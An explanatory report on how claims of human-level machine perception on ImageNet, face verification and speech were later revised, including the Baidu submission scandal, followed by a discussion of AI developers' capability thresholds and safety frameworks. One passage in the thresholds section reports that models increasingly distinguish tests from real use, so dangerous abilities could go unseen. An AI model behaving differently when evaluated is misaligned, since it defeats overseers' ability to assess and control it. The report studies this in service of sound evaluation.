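# Revised Claims of Superhuman Perception and What They Teach About AI Capability Thresholds

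## What a claim of human-level perception compares

Machine perception is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) that deals with recognising things in images, sound and other sensory data. Between 2014 and 2017, several research groups announced that their systems had matched or beaten people at it. The claims covered classifying photographs from ImageNet, a large collection used to test image recognition, deciding whether two photographs show the same face, and transcribing telephone conversations. Later work qualified all of these claims, for different reasons and to different degrees. The history matters again because AI developers now have to judge, in much the same way, whether a new model is capable enough to be dangerous, for instance by helping an amateur make a biological weapon.

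Any claim of human-level perception has six parts. Suppose a team builds a program that identifies birds. The *task* is to name the species of a bird in a photograph. The *test set* is a fixed collection of 400 photographs that the program did not see in training, each with a label that the team treats as the right answer. The *scoring rule* allows one guess per photograph and counts it as right if it matches the label. The *machine score* is an error rate of 8%, or 32 photographs. The *human baseline* is an error rate of 10%, or 40 photographs, from one experienced birdwatcher who took the same test. The *sentence* is the team's conclusion, "our program identifies birds better than people do."

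That sentence makes a claim about birds and people in general, which the results don't establish. They show only that the program made eight fewer mistakes than this birdwatcher on these photographs. Most disputes over human-level claims are about whether a narrow result like this supports the general claim.

A human baseline is the score of particular people on a test, used for comparison with a machine's score. It depends on who those people were, how much practice they had, how long they could look and whether they had a list of the possible answers. *Human parity* is the claim that a machine's score equals a human baseline on a given test, and "superhuman" is the claim that it is better. People often use both terms without naming the test, which is a large part of why the terms mislead.

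### Scoring rules

In image recognition tests, a photograph labeled "desk" may also show a lamp, a mug and a keyboard. To avoid penalizing a system for naming the mug, scorers can let it submit five guesses. *Top-5 error* is the share of images for which the correct label is not among the five. If the label is missing from all five guesses on 60 images out of 1,000, the top-5 error is 6%. Top-1 error counts only the first guess, so it can't be lower than top-5 error for the same ranked guesses. The five-guess rule somewhat favors programs, because a program automatically ranks every category on the list, whereas a person has to remember that a category exists before guessing it.

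Speech recognition needs a rule for whole sentences. The scorer starts from a reference transcript, which a person has prepared, and lines it up with the machine's transcript so as to need as few corrections as possible. *Word error rate* (WER) is the number of inserted, deleted and substituted words divided by the number of words in the reference:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{I + D + S}{N}, \qquad N = C + D + S$$

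Here *I*, *D* and *S* count the insertions, deletions and substitutions, *C* counts the correct words, and *N* is the number of words in the reference. If the reference is "please call me back on Monday" and the machine transcript is "well please call be back Monday", the machine has inserted "well", substituted "be" for "me" and deleted "on". Three errors in a six-word reference give a WER of 50%, even though four of the six words are correct. Because insertions increase the numerator but not the denominator, a bad enough transcript can have a WER above 100%.

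WER gives every word the same weight, so missing a stutter counts as much as getting the day of the week wrong. It also depends on what counts as a word. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, had a linguist audit the reference transcripts of a well-known set of telephone conversations. Most of the changes that followed had nothing to do with mishearing. A script supplied with the test had expanded every contraction, turning "I'm" into "I am", so a machine that misheard "I'm" as "um" made two errors instead of one. The same rule can also count a correct word twice. Because human transcribers tend to leave out words that carry little meaning, Faria and colleagues also calculated precision, the share of transcribed words that are correct, which does not penalise omissions.

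*Face verification* means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. A typical system calculates how similar the two faces are and declares a match if the similarity exceeds a cut-off. Its accuracy is the share of pairs it judges correctly. The system makes a *false match* when it matches photographs of two different people, and a *false non-match* when it fails to match two photographs of the same person. The *false match rate* is the share of pairs showing different people that the system declares a match. Raising the cut-off lowers this rate but causes more false non-matches.

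Accuracy combines the two kinds of error, which can make a system look better than it is. If a system makes ten errors of each kind on a test with 500 same-person pairs and 500 different-person pairs, its accuracy is 98% and its false match rate is 2%. If someone then used it at the same cut-off to compare one photograph with a database of a million strangers, it would return about 20,000 false matches. The accuracy figure was correct for the balanced test, but it doesn't show how well the system would search a large database.

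### What a larger test fixes and what it does not

Had the bird team picked another 400 photographs, both scores would have come out a little differently. The usual measure of this sampling error is the standard error. For an error rate *p* on *n* independent items it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the birdwatcher, *p* is 0.10 and *n* is 400, which gives 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. For the program, with *p* at 0.08, it is about 1.4 points. To get the standard error of the gap between two independent scores, one squares both figures, adds them and takes the square root. Here that comes to about 2.0 points, and the gap itself is 2 points. A gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, would turn up by luck about one time in three if the program and the birdwatcher were equally good. With 10,000 photographs and the same error rates, the standard error of the gap shrinks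 to 0.4 points, and luck stops being a plausible explanation. (Treating the scores as independent is a simplification. Both came from the same photographs, and looking at the ones on which only one of the two erred would usually give a sharper comparison.)

The formula assumes that test items are independent. Words from one telephone call are not, because they share a speaker, a topic and a line, so a thousand of them carry less information than a thousand words from many calls. The formula also covers only the uncertainty that comes from which items happened to be in the test. A baseline from one birdwatcher also depends on which birdwatcher was chosen, and adding more photographs does not reduce that uncertainty.

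Some faults remain however large the test is. *Label error* is a wrong answer in the answer key. If 3% of the labels are wrong, a perfect observer scores an error rate of 3%, and the difference between two scores near that level may depend on which observer better reproduces the key's mistakes. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data in a system's training or test and the data it meets later. For example, the test may use clear daylight photographs when the system will be used on blurred ones taken at dusk. A *demographic differential* is a difference in error rate between groups of people, such as by race, sex or age. An average can hide a large differential. If the error rate is 2% for five-sixths of the speakers on a test and 20% for the rest, the average is 5%.

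### Withdrawn, revised, or true only of the test

People often call a claim "debunked" when quite different things have happened to it. The bird program can show the differences.

Suppose the team discovers that some of the 400 photographs were in the program's training data and retracts its score. This is a *result withdrawn*. The comparison is now missing one of its two numbers, so there is no evidence either way until someone tests the program on photographs it wasn't trained on.

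Suppose instead that another group gives the same test to ten birdwatchers, lets them practise first, and finds an average error rate of 6%. This is a *figure revised by later measurement*. The program's error rate is still 8%, but that is now worse than the human baseline. The announcement was wrong about skilled birdwatchers, though the same claim would be true of a program that had a 4% error rate the next year. A revision can also favour the program, for instance when a corrected answer key shows that some answers marked wrong were right.

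In another case, both numbers hold up under every check, but when someone tests the program on pictures from garden cameras, it errs 30% of the time and the birdwatcher 12%. This is a *claim that stood on its test but did not generalise*. The measurements were correct, but the claim went beyond what they covered. It can be corrected by narrowing it or by collecting a wider test. One claim can need more than one of these corrections, usually from different people, years apart.

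### Capability thresholds

A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards, such as tighter security around the model or filters on what users can get from it. Developers set out their thresholds in documents called safety frameworks. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most such efforts are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of them into law.

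OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, sets two capability levels. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. The levels apply to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI's ability to improve itself. They concern severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework is due for replacement. OpenAI said in August 2026 that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. No successor seems to have appeared by early December.

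Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes version 3.1 of the laboratory's Frontier Safety Framework, dated 17 April 2026 and still the newest in late September. That version added lower "tracked" levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. The framework also has an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, to warn that a model may reach that level soon, perhaps before the next scheduled assessment. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, still contains separate assessments for critical and tracked levels.

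Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, works under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026. A page last updated on 2 December still listed that version as current (Anthropic, 2026). The policy's thresholds cover help with known and with novel chemical or biological weapons, AI systems in sensitive positions that could carry out sabotage, and the automation of research. For each threshold, the company gives its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. The company says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will be used to decide whether a model has passed a threshold. A developer may have to settle on a test set and a scoring rule when the model is otherwise ready for release, whereas the bird team had both before it had a score.

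Several of the thresholds depend on *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the tools they already had. Like a parity claim, an uplift claim needs a human baseline, and the developers use different ones. For its High biological level, OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Google, according to Rijo, compares it with having no generative AI at all. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. People who already have a 2023 chatbot start from a higher baseline, so the same new model may show less uplift over that baseline than over the other two.

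The machine's side of the comparison is also uncertain. Its score depends partly on *elicitation*, the use of prompting, tools or further training to get a model's best performance. A low score may reflect poor elicitation more than the model's limits. A model may also perform differently because it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

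A developer can declare a threshold crossed too early or too late. If it does so too early, it spends money and staff time on safeguards the model did not need, delays a useful product and probably turns away biologists or security engineers with honest questions. If it does so too late, people who mean harm get the model before the safeguards are ready. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar dilemma for governments, which can entrench ineffective measures by acting too soon or leave society exposed by waiting for conclusive data. As with the cut-off in face verification, more caution reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and the two kinds are rarely equally harmful.

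Developers have responded by taking precautions before they are sure a model has reached a threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for cyberattacks in a coming model named Astra. On that basis, it tightened security and paused some internal work with the model. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI stated in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. The August statement is much weaker than a claim of parity, which asserts that a machine has reached the baseline and which a better measurement can prove wrong. A developer that cannot rule out a capability asserts only that its evidence leaves the question open. If the model later turns out weaker than feared, the precaution was unnecessary, but the statement may still have been true when the company made it.

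## The 2015 claims to beat people at ImageNet

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge was a yearly contest, begun in 2010, in which programs sorted photographs from the internet into 1,000 categories. Teams trained their programs on 1.2 million labelled photographs and checked their progress on 50,000 more, the validation set. The organisers scored the teams on a test set of 100,000 photographs whose labels they kept secret. A team uploaded its guesses to the contest's server, which returned a top-5 error.

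The winning error rate in the ImageNet competition fell from 16.4% in 2012 to 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014, according to the past results listed in *Deep Image*, a paper by Wu, Yan and colleagues (2015) at the Chinese search company Baidu. The 2014 winner was GoogLeNet, a neural network from Google. Nobody knew how well a person would do on the same test.

People make errors on the ImageNet test even though people labelled its photographs, because the labellers answered an easier question. To fill the category "Border terrier", the organisers searched the web for that phrase and paid workers to say whether each photograph showed one. A contestant has to pick from 1,000 categories, about 120 of which are dog breeds. Andrej Karpathy, who worked in the Stanford laboratory that ran the contest, made this point in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (2014) before describing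 how he had taken the test himself. He notes on his website that people still jokingly call him "the reference human for ImageNet".

### One annotator and a list of 1,000 categories

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, the contest's official history by Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), gives the formal account of the experiment. The annotator saw one photograph beside a list of all 1,000 categories, each with 13 example images from the training set. The list grouped related categories, such as motor vehicles, and the annotator could scroll through it or search it by text. He then clicked on five categories.

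Getting a competitive human score on ImageNet was very hard. Karpathy first thought of hiring workers online, then of paying undergraduates, and then gathered colleagues from his laboratory who knew the contest well. He also used GoogLeNet's predictions to cut the list to about 100 categories per photograph. People still overlooked categories, and their error rates reached 13–15%. He concluded that the most efficient approach was to train himself to do the task.

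Andrej Karpathy practised on 500 validation photographs and then labelled 1,500 from the test set, at about one a minute. Many took him seconds, but one of a dog, bird or monkey could take several minutes. He said he enjoyed only the first 200 or so. His top-5 error was 5.1%, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same photographs.

Russakovsky and colleagues tested the 1.7-point gap between Karpathy, whom they call annotator A1, and GoogLeNet as if the two scores came from separate sets of photographs. On that test, a lead this large would arise about 2% of the time if the two were equally good. A sharper comparison uses only the photographs that one got right and the other got wrong. The published totals imply 118 of these, 72 that only Karpathy got right and 46 that only GoogLeNet got right. If the two were equally good, a split at least this favourable to Karpathy would happen only about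 1% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that this one person beat this one program in 2014.

A second annotator, A2, practised on 100 photographs and then labelled 258, with an error rate of 12.0%, against 5.8% for GoogLeNet on the same photographs. In about half of the errors, A2 had not thought of the right category. Had Russakovsky and colleagues tested only A2, GoogLeNet would have been reported as superhuman in 2014, with about half the human error rate. Even the 2013 winner, at 11.7%, would have been level with people. The date at which machines passed "human performance" therefore depended on one researcher's willingness to practise on a few hundred images.

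Of the 204 photographs that both annotators labelled, both were right on 174, only A1 on 19, only A2 on 6, and neither on 5. Russakovsky and colleagues used these figures to calculate an error of 2.4% for an "optimistic" human who is right whenever at least one of the two is. GoogLeNet's error on the same photographs was 4.9%. The researchers judged two of the five remaining human errors to be mistakes in the official labels. A real pair of people could not count on such a score, because they would have to choose five of their ten combined guesses without knowing which was right. Five errors are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. Still, the two annotators tended to fail on different photographs, so people working together could probably have done better than A1 alone.

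### How the errors differed

Russakovsky and colleagues manually reviewed GoogLeNet's 102 errors and Karpathy's 76 errors on the 1,500 photographs. The table shows the main causes they found.

| Cause of error | GoogLeNet | Karpathy |
|---|---|---|
| Several objects from the list in one photograph | 24 | 12 |
| Small or thin object | 22 | 0 |
| Filter applied to the photograph | 13 | 0 |
| Abstract form, such as a sketch, toy or statue | 6 | 0 |
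| Fine distinctions, such as breeds of dog | 7 | 28 |
| Annotator unaware of the category | does not apply | 18 |
| Too few example images | does not apply | 4 |

GoogLeNet failed to recognize things that people recognize easily, such as an ant on a stem or a person wearing sunglasses. It also missed a bow drawn with a moving light in a night photograph. People can often identify a barely visible object from its surroundings, for example by guessing that a few feathers near someone's hand belong to a quill.

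Karpathy's errors were mostly of another kind. Of his 76 errors, 28 came from confusing similar species or breeds and 18 from not realising that a category was on the list. Both kinds are failures of knowledge and memory more than of sight. Without those 18 errors, his error rate would have been 3.9%, lower than any of the machine scores announced over the following months. A few more errors came from the examples, since an annotator who sees 13 black Kelpies, an Australian breed of sheepdog, may reasonably rule out a brown one.

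About five of the 1,500 photographs had the wrong official label, a rate of 0.3%. That is small compared with GoogLeNet's 6.8% error rate, but companies soon based their announcements on even smaller margins.

### Microsoft and Google pass 5.1%

The first such announcement came from Microsoft. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, reported a top-5 error of 4.94% and gave their paper the subtitle *Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification*. They had changed a basic component of the network. In most image networks of the time, each unit passed on positive signals and replaced negative ones with zero. In theirs, a unit computed

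$$f(y) = \max(0, y) + a\,\min(0, y)$$

where *y* is the incoming signal and *a* is a number that the network learns during training. Setting *a* to zero gives back the ordinary unit. They also worked out how large a network's starting values should be for very deep networks to train at all.

The 4.94% error rate came from combining six networks. The best single network had an error rate of 5.71% on the validation set, higher than Karpathy's. Microsoft was therefore comparing six combined networks with one person, although Russakovsky and colleagues had already suggested that several people together would make fewer errors than one.

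Kaiming He and colleagues wrote that a better score on this one dataset did not mean that machines were better than people at recognising objects in general. On common objects, machines still made obvious errors in cases that people find trivial. The researchers also noted that the test favoured machines in one respect, because it asked for the breed of dogs such as the komondor, which most people can recognise only as a dog. The system's error rate varied widely between categories. It made no errors in 113 of them, but missed 49% of letter openers, 38% of spotlights and 36% of restaurants.

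AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* dates Microsoft's score to 6 February 2015 and Google's to 11 February. Google's researchers also combined several networks, which they trained with batch normalisation, a method that speeds up training by keeping the signals inside a network within a steady range. They too described their result, 4.82% on the test set, as better than human accuracy.

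Neither lead was large enough to support the claim. Karpathy's 5.1% came from 1,500 photographs, so its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.051 \times 0.949}{1500}} \approx 0.0057$$

or 0.57 percentage points. The 95% interval, which extends about two standard errors either way, runs from roughly 4.0% to 6.2%. Had he labelled a different 1,500 photographs, his score could easily have come out anywhere in that range. Microsoft's lead over him was 0.16 points. On 1,500 photographs that is two or three pictures, fewer than the number with wrong labels. If Karpathy and Microsoft's system had been exactly equal, a gap at least that large in one direction or the other would have turned up more than three times in four.

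Microsoft's score was precise, with a standard error of about 0.07 points, because it came from 100,000 photographs. The comparison was still uncertain because Karpathy's score was imprecise. A system would have needed an error rate below about 4.0% to show clearly that it was better than him, and Google's 4.82% was also well above that.

Even that would have been a result about Karpathy. As with the single birdwatcher, the interval doesn't account for the choice of person, which mattered far more than the choice of photographs. A1 and A2 differed by 6.9 points, more than forty times Microsoft's lead. A claim about people in general requires testing several people trained to a stated standard. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar et al., 2020) later tested five.

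Karpathy objected to this use of his score almost immediately. In an update to his post on 14 February 2015, he wrote that "Human accuracy is not a point" and described it as a curve on which people trade effort and expertise against errors. His own error rate was 5.1%, while colleagues with little training or patience had rates of up to 15%. He guessed from the kinds of mistakes he had made that a group of very dedicated experts, whom nobody had yet tested, might get down to 3%, with about 2% as an optimistic limit. If he was right, every system of early 2015 was still well behind the best people. His original figure has stayed in use longer than the update. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, an attempt to date machine progress against human ability, cites the passage on annotator A1.

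### Baidu's 200 submissions

Baidu had been working towards the same figure. Kaiming He and colleagues list Baidu's system, Deep Image, at 5.98%. A later version of the *Deep Image* paper gave 5.33%, from six networks trained on a purpose-built supercomputer with 144 graphics processors. Wu and colleagues wrote then that the system had "almost achieved the human performance". Given the uncertainty in the human figure, Baidu's "almost" at 5.33% is not really different from Microsoft's "surpassing" at 4.94%. On 11 May 2015, Baidu reported 4.58%, the lowest error at the time.

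The contest's server displayed a limit of two submissions a week. On 14 May 2015, the organisers noticed something odd, and in a notice published on 19 May they wrote that an unnamed group had used several accounts to get round the limit (ImageNet, 2015). In a second notice, on 2 June, they named Baidu and reported that the team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, including more than 40 in five days in March. The limit would have allowed about 48 submissions over the whole period.

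The organisers told Baidu that its results were "not directly comparable" with those of other teams. They also "requested" that it stay away from the server and the contest for 12 months, though it is hard to see how Baidu could have refused. Press reports went further, and Engadget's *Baidu caught gaming recent supercomputer performance test* (2015) described the result as "stricken from the books" and the company as banned. The organisers did not suggest in their notice that the team had invented its score, and as far as anyone has shown, the server did return 4.58%.

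The team first left the paper up and added a note, which VentureBeat printed in full. In it, they admitted to more than 200 submissions, apologised and promised updates as their "understanding of the results improves". They later withdrew the whole paper, including its results on other tests, which nobody had disputed. The notice on the surviving record of *Deep Image* gives the reason as "a mistake related to ImageNet server submission". The abstract there mentions excellent results on several tests but gives no ImageNet figure. Microsoft's and Google's scores were unaffected.

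Baidu investigated and published its findings in June. It concluded that a team leader had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit, and it dismissed him. The company did not name him, but it had earlier told the South China Morning Post that the team's leader was Ren Wu, *Deep Image*'s first author.

Wu had signed the team's apology. After his dismissal, he told AIwire that the team had broken no rules and that the charge of cheating was "completely baseless". He read "you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week" as a limit on each person. The paper had five authors, so by his count the team could have made ten submissions a week, or about 260 over the project. He admitted that the team had twice gone over ten in a week, and said he had apologised for that reason, at his management's request. He now considered the apology his biggest mistake.

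His reading of the sentence is possible, since the page addressed whoever was uploading, but it does not explain why five authors needed 30 accounts. *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal*, a blog post that goes through the organisers' graphs, raises two more objections. A limit per person would reward teams for listing more authors, and no other team seems to have read the rule that way, since Baidu made more submissions than all the others combined.

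Some observers were more sympathetic. In *Baidu and the Imagenet Challenge* (2015), the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence criticised his own field for giving a score on "a data set of pictures" so much weight that someone under pressure would break rules for it. In a later post, *AI 'cheating' scandal makes computer science sound like a sport* (2015), he found Wu's explanation plausible and noted that it could be checked against the organisers' full record of submissions.

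### What repeated testing adds to a score

In their June notice, the organisers said a team could benefit from extra submissions by entering many similar versions of its system and reporting whichever did best, or by using the test scores to decide what to build next.

The first of these has a limit that one can calculate. Suppose that a team has 200 versions that are all equally good, with a true error of about 4.6%. Each gets a slightly different score on the test, depending on whether it happens to suit those particular photographs. On 100,000 photographs the standard error is about 0.066 points. If the versions err independently of one another, the best of *k* scores beats the true figure, on average, by

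$$\text{gain} \approx SE \times m_k$$

where $m_k$ is the expected value of the largest of *k* random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For 200 draws, $m_k$ is about 2.75, so the gain is about 0.18 points. Baidu's lead over Google was 0.24 points, the difference between 4.58% and 4.82%. Picking the luckiest entry could therefore have produced up to three-quarters of it.

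The gain grows slowly with the number of submissions. For the 48 that the rules allowed, $m_k$ is about 2.23 and the gain is about 0.15 points. On this calculation, breaking the rule added only 0.03 points to what a team could gain by making all its permitted submissions and reporting the best result. This is a good reason to distrust small leads on this test, even between teams that kept to the limit.

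The figure of 0.18 points is an upper bound on what picking the best entry could have gained, for two reasons. First, the entries were not independent. They came from one team and were often small variations on one design, so they made many of the same mistakes. If one of two versions is right and the other wrong on only 1% of photographs, their scores can't drift far apart by luck, and the best of 200 such versions gains only about 0.06 points. Second, the entries were not equally good. According to *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal*, the scores were widely scattered and improved over the months. Luck could not have made a December version with an error of 6% the best entry in May, so the best score was effectively picked from far fewer than 200 entries.

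The bound does not apply to the second way of gaining an advantage, in which a team changes its system a little, keeps the change if the test score improves and then tries again. Lucky gains can add up over many submissions as the team in effect slowly learns the hidden labels, and the total can exceed 0.18 points. The same blog post cites three tight clusters of late submissions as a sign that the team was tuning its system against the test set, and calls the tuning deliberate. The clusters are consistent with that, but also with a team making final adjustments and checking them too often, and the blogger did not have access to the team's records. The organisers had the records, but wrote that they could not work with any team to interpret its results because they had to stay neutral.

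It therefore remains unclear whether Deep Image was better than Google's system, but this does not affect the comparison with people. With or without an extra 0.18 points, Baidu's score, like Microsoft's and Google's, falls within the range of 4.0% to 6.2% that is consistent with Karpathy's results on 1,500 photographs.

By 2015 there was also a wider worry that the whole field, after years of choosing methods by their ImageNet scores, as the rules allowed, might have fitted them to one set of photographs. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt explains why statistical theory gives grounds for this worry, and writes that benchmarks in general "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". When Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested ImageNet systems on newly collected photographs, accuracy fell, but their results suggested that reuse of the old test set was not the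 cause.

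## ImageNet measured again with new labels, new images and trained people

The claims of early 2015 depended on one person's 5.1% error rate and on a fixed set of photographs, each with one official label. Over the following decade, researchers collected new photographs, relabeled the old ones and trained more people to take the test. They mostly worked with ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, whose labels are public. They also reported accuracy, the share of photographs a system gets right, whereas the contest had reported error.

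### New photographs from the same source

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a second test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the steps that had produced the validation photographs. They took candidates that had been uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, then looked at grids of 48 candidates for one category and picked those that showed it. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the share who picked it is its *selection frequency*, a rough measure of how clearly it shows what its label names.

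The grids also contained some of the original photographs, so the researchers could see how often workers selected those. For each category, they drew ten new photographs with a spread of selection frequencies similar to that of the originals, 10,000 in all, and removed any with wrong labels.

Every system tested did worse on ImageNetV2 than on the original set. First-guess accuracy typically fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. PNASNet, which had led on the original set, fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With five guesses, its accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, which put one of the best systems of 2018 between the contest winners of 2013 and 2014.

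The rise in a system's error rate *L* has three possible sources:

$$L_{S'} - L_S = \underbrace{(L_D - L_S)}_{\text{overfitting}} + \underbrace{(L_{D'} - L_D)}_{\text{different photographs}} + \underbrace{(L_{S'} - L_{D'})}_{\text{luck}}$$

Here *S* and *S′* are the old and new test sets, and *D* and *D′* are the hypothetical, unlimited populations of photographs they sample. Chance can't explain much, because the sampling error on 10,000 photographs is about one percentage point either way. Overfitting was a more serious possibility, because researchers had reused the old photographs for years.

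If overfitting were the cause, the newest systems should have suffered most, since they came after the most tuning. Recht and colleagues found the reverse. Across all the systems, accuracy on the two sets followed a straight line:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \times \text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2$$

A system that scored ten points higher than another on the old photographs scored about eleven points higher on the new ones, and the ranking hardly changed. The years of progress on the old test were therefore real, although the researchers acknowledged that overfitting could still have lowered every system's score on the new photographs by the same amount.

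They thought it more likely that the V2 photographs were slightly harder. To check this, they built two more test sets from the same pool of candidates. When they used the ten most often selected photographs in each category, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original set. When they accepted any photograph that at least 70% of workers had selected, it was 3.2 points lower. On V2 itself, it was 11.8 points lower. The labels were correct in all three sets, but average accuracy differed by 14 points between the easiest set and the hardest. Nearly all the neural networks in the study scored within a range about that wide.

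A simple model shows why harder photographs would leave the ranking alone. Suppose that the difficulty of photographs follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and that each system has a single level of skill, *s*. On certain assumptions, its accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. Raising *μ* lowers every system's accuracy, but a more skilful system still comes out ahead. Recht and colleagues offered this as an illustration only.

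Judged by selection frequency, the new photographs should have been no harder than the originals. V2 had been matched to the original on that measure, and its average was even slightly higher, at 73% compared with 71%. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced the problem to the matching. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how many people would pick a photograph. Most of what a Flickr search returns is a poor example of the category, so a candidate with a high score is often a mediocre photograph that happened to get generous workers. The original photographs had already been filtered, so the same score was more likely to be deserved. Matching the scores therefore selected new photographs that were weaker examples than the originals.

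The size of this effect depends on the number of workers. With the settings Engstrom and colleagues use to illustrate their model, ten workers per photograph would leave 29% of the "matched" set looking like the unfiltered pool, and 40 workers would leave 9%. When they showed both sets to 40 workers per photograph, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original and 80.7% for V2. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that only 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. This supports the original guess about harder photographs, but it doesn't show whether people would find them harder too.

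### ObjectNet, a larger shift

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) designed *ObjectNet* to differ from ImageNet, which Recht and colleagues had wanted V2 to resemble. People who post photographs online tend to show a chair upright, in a suitable room and from a familiar angle, and a system can come to rely on those habits. To avoid this, they paid workers to photograph household objects at home, with instructions on their phones about which of four rooms to use, which of three angles to shoot from and which way to turn the object. They kept 50,000 of the 95,824 photographs, in 313 categories. On the 113 categories that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, they reported a drop in performance of 40–45%.

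Part of that drop may have another cause. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) and *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) argue that the systems had learned from pictures of single objects and were then tested on cluttered scenes. Barbu and colleagues describe ObjectNet's objects as mostly centred and unobstructed, often against fairly plain backgrounds. They also concede that a few of the objects and poses are hard for people.

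Newer models have mostly closed this gap. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports that a model from Meta scored 88.2% on the 113 shared categories, slightly above its 85.4% on ImageNet, and 79.0% on all 313. On V2 the model scored 80.2%, which is 5.2 points below its ImageNet score but above the 74.6% predicted by the line from 2019. The model was trained on 5.4 billion captioned images from the web and not on the labels of these tests, so it was less likely to learn patterns specific to one collection.

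### Five trained people take the test

Shankar and five colleagues, three of whom had also worked on V2, spent about a year measuring how well people did on the original validation set and V2. They started with the labels. Three of them, known as A, B and C, collected the first guesses of 72 systems on 40,683 photographs, roughly half from each set. Over three months, they marked each of the 182,597 distinct guesses right or wrong.

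A photograph could now have more than one correct label, and about 18% of the original photographs did. Some showed several objects from the list. Others fitted overlapping categories. For example, an African elephant with tusks is also a "tusker", which ImageNet lists separately. In a few, nobody could tell whether the water was a lake or the sea. *Multi-label accuracy* is the share of photographs for which a single guess matches any label the reviewers judged valid.

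The typical system scored 8.9 points below its multi-label accuracy when it had one guess at the single official label, and 7.4 points above it when it had five. ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so a system that can't tell them apart can still be marked correct by naming all five.

After a six-month break, D and E joined the first three, and all five trained on 3,000 validation photographs that would not appear in the test. They practiced on groups they found difficult, including terriers, monkeys and insects, with immediate feedback. They wrote notes on how to distinguish 431 of the categories and got help with the dogs from a competition judge. They also had 100 example photographs per category, compared with Karpathy's 13.

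The test took place in December 2019 and January 2020 and used 1,000 original photographs and 1,000 from V2, shuffled together. People took 26 seconds over a typical photograph but up to 40 minutes over the hardest, and a typical person needed 36 hours for the whole set. The answer key still included only answers that machines had given, so a person who correctly named something no machine had would have been marked wrong. To fix this, the five did one more review, checking the human answers mixed in with machine ones, without being able to look up their own.

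| Multi-label accuracy (%) | Original, all | V2, all | Original, objects only | V2, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a standard network | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| FixRes, the best system | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
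| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

On the original photographs, the best system of early 2020 was about as accurate as well-trained people. Person E beat it by 1.8 points, and a test on the photographs that only one of the two got right gave a p-value of 0.037. This is weaker evidence than that p-value would normally be, because E was the best of five people. Person D got two more photographs right than the system did.

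Shankar and colleagues estimate that all five people scored 3 to 9 points better than the best systems of early 2015, when He and colleagues announced that they had surpassed human performance. Some of that difference comes from the scoring rule, and some from better training than Karpathy had. Even so, the claim was wrong about trained people when Microsoft and Google made it.

People and machines differed more clearly on V2. FixRes's score fell by 5.9 points, which more than doubled its error rate, from 4.5% to 10.4%. Each person's score changed by less than one point, and C's went up. All five people scored higher than FixRes, although A's lead was small enough to be luck. So the photographs that online workers had picked less often were harder for machines but no harder for people who knew the categories. The bias that Engstrom and colleagues found explains how such photographs got into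 V2, but not why only the machines had trouble with them.

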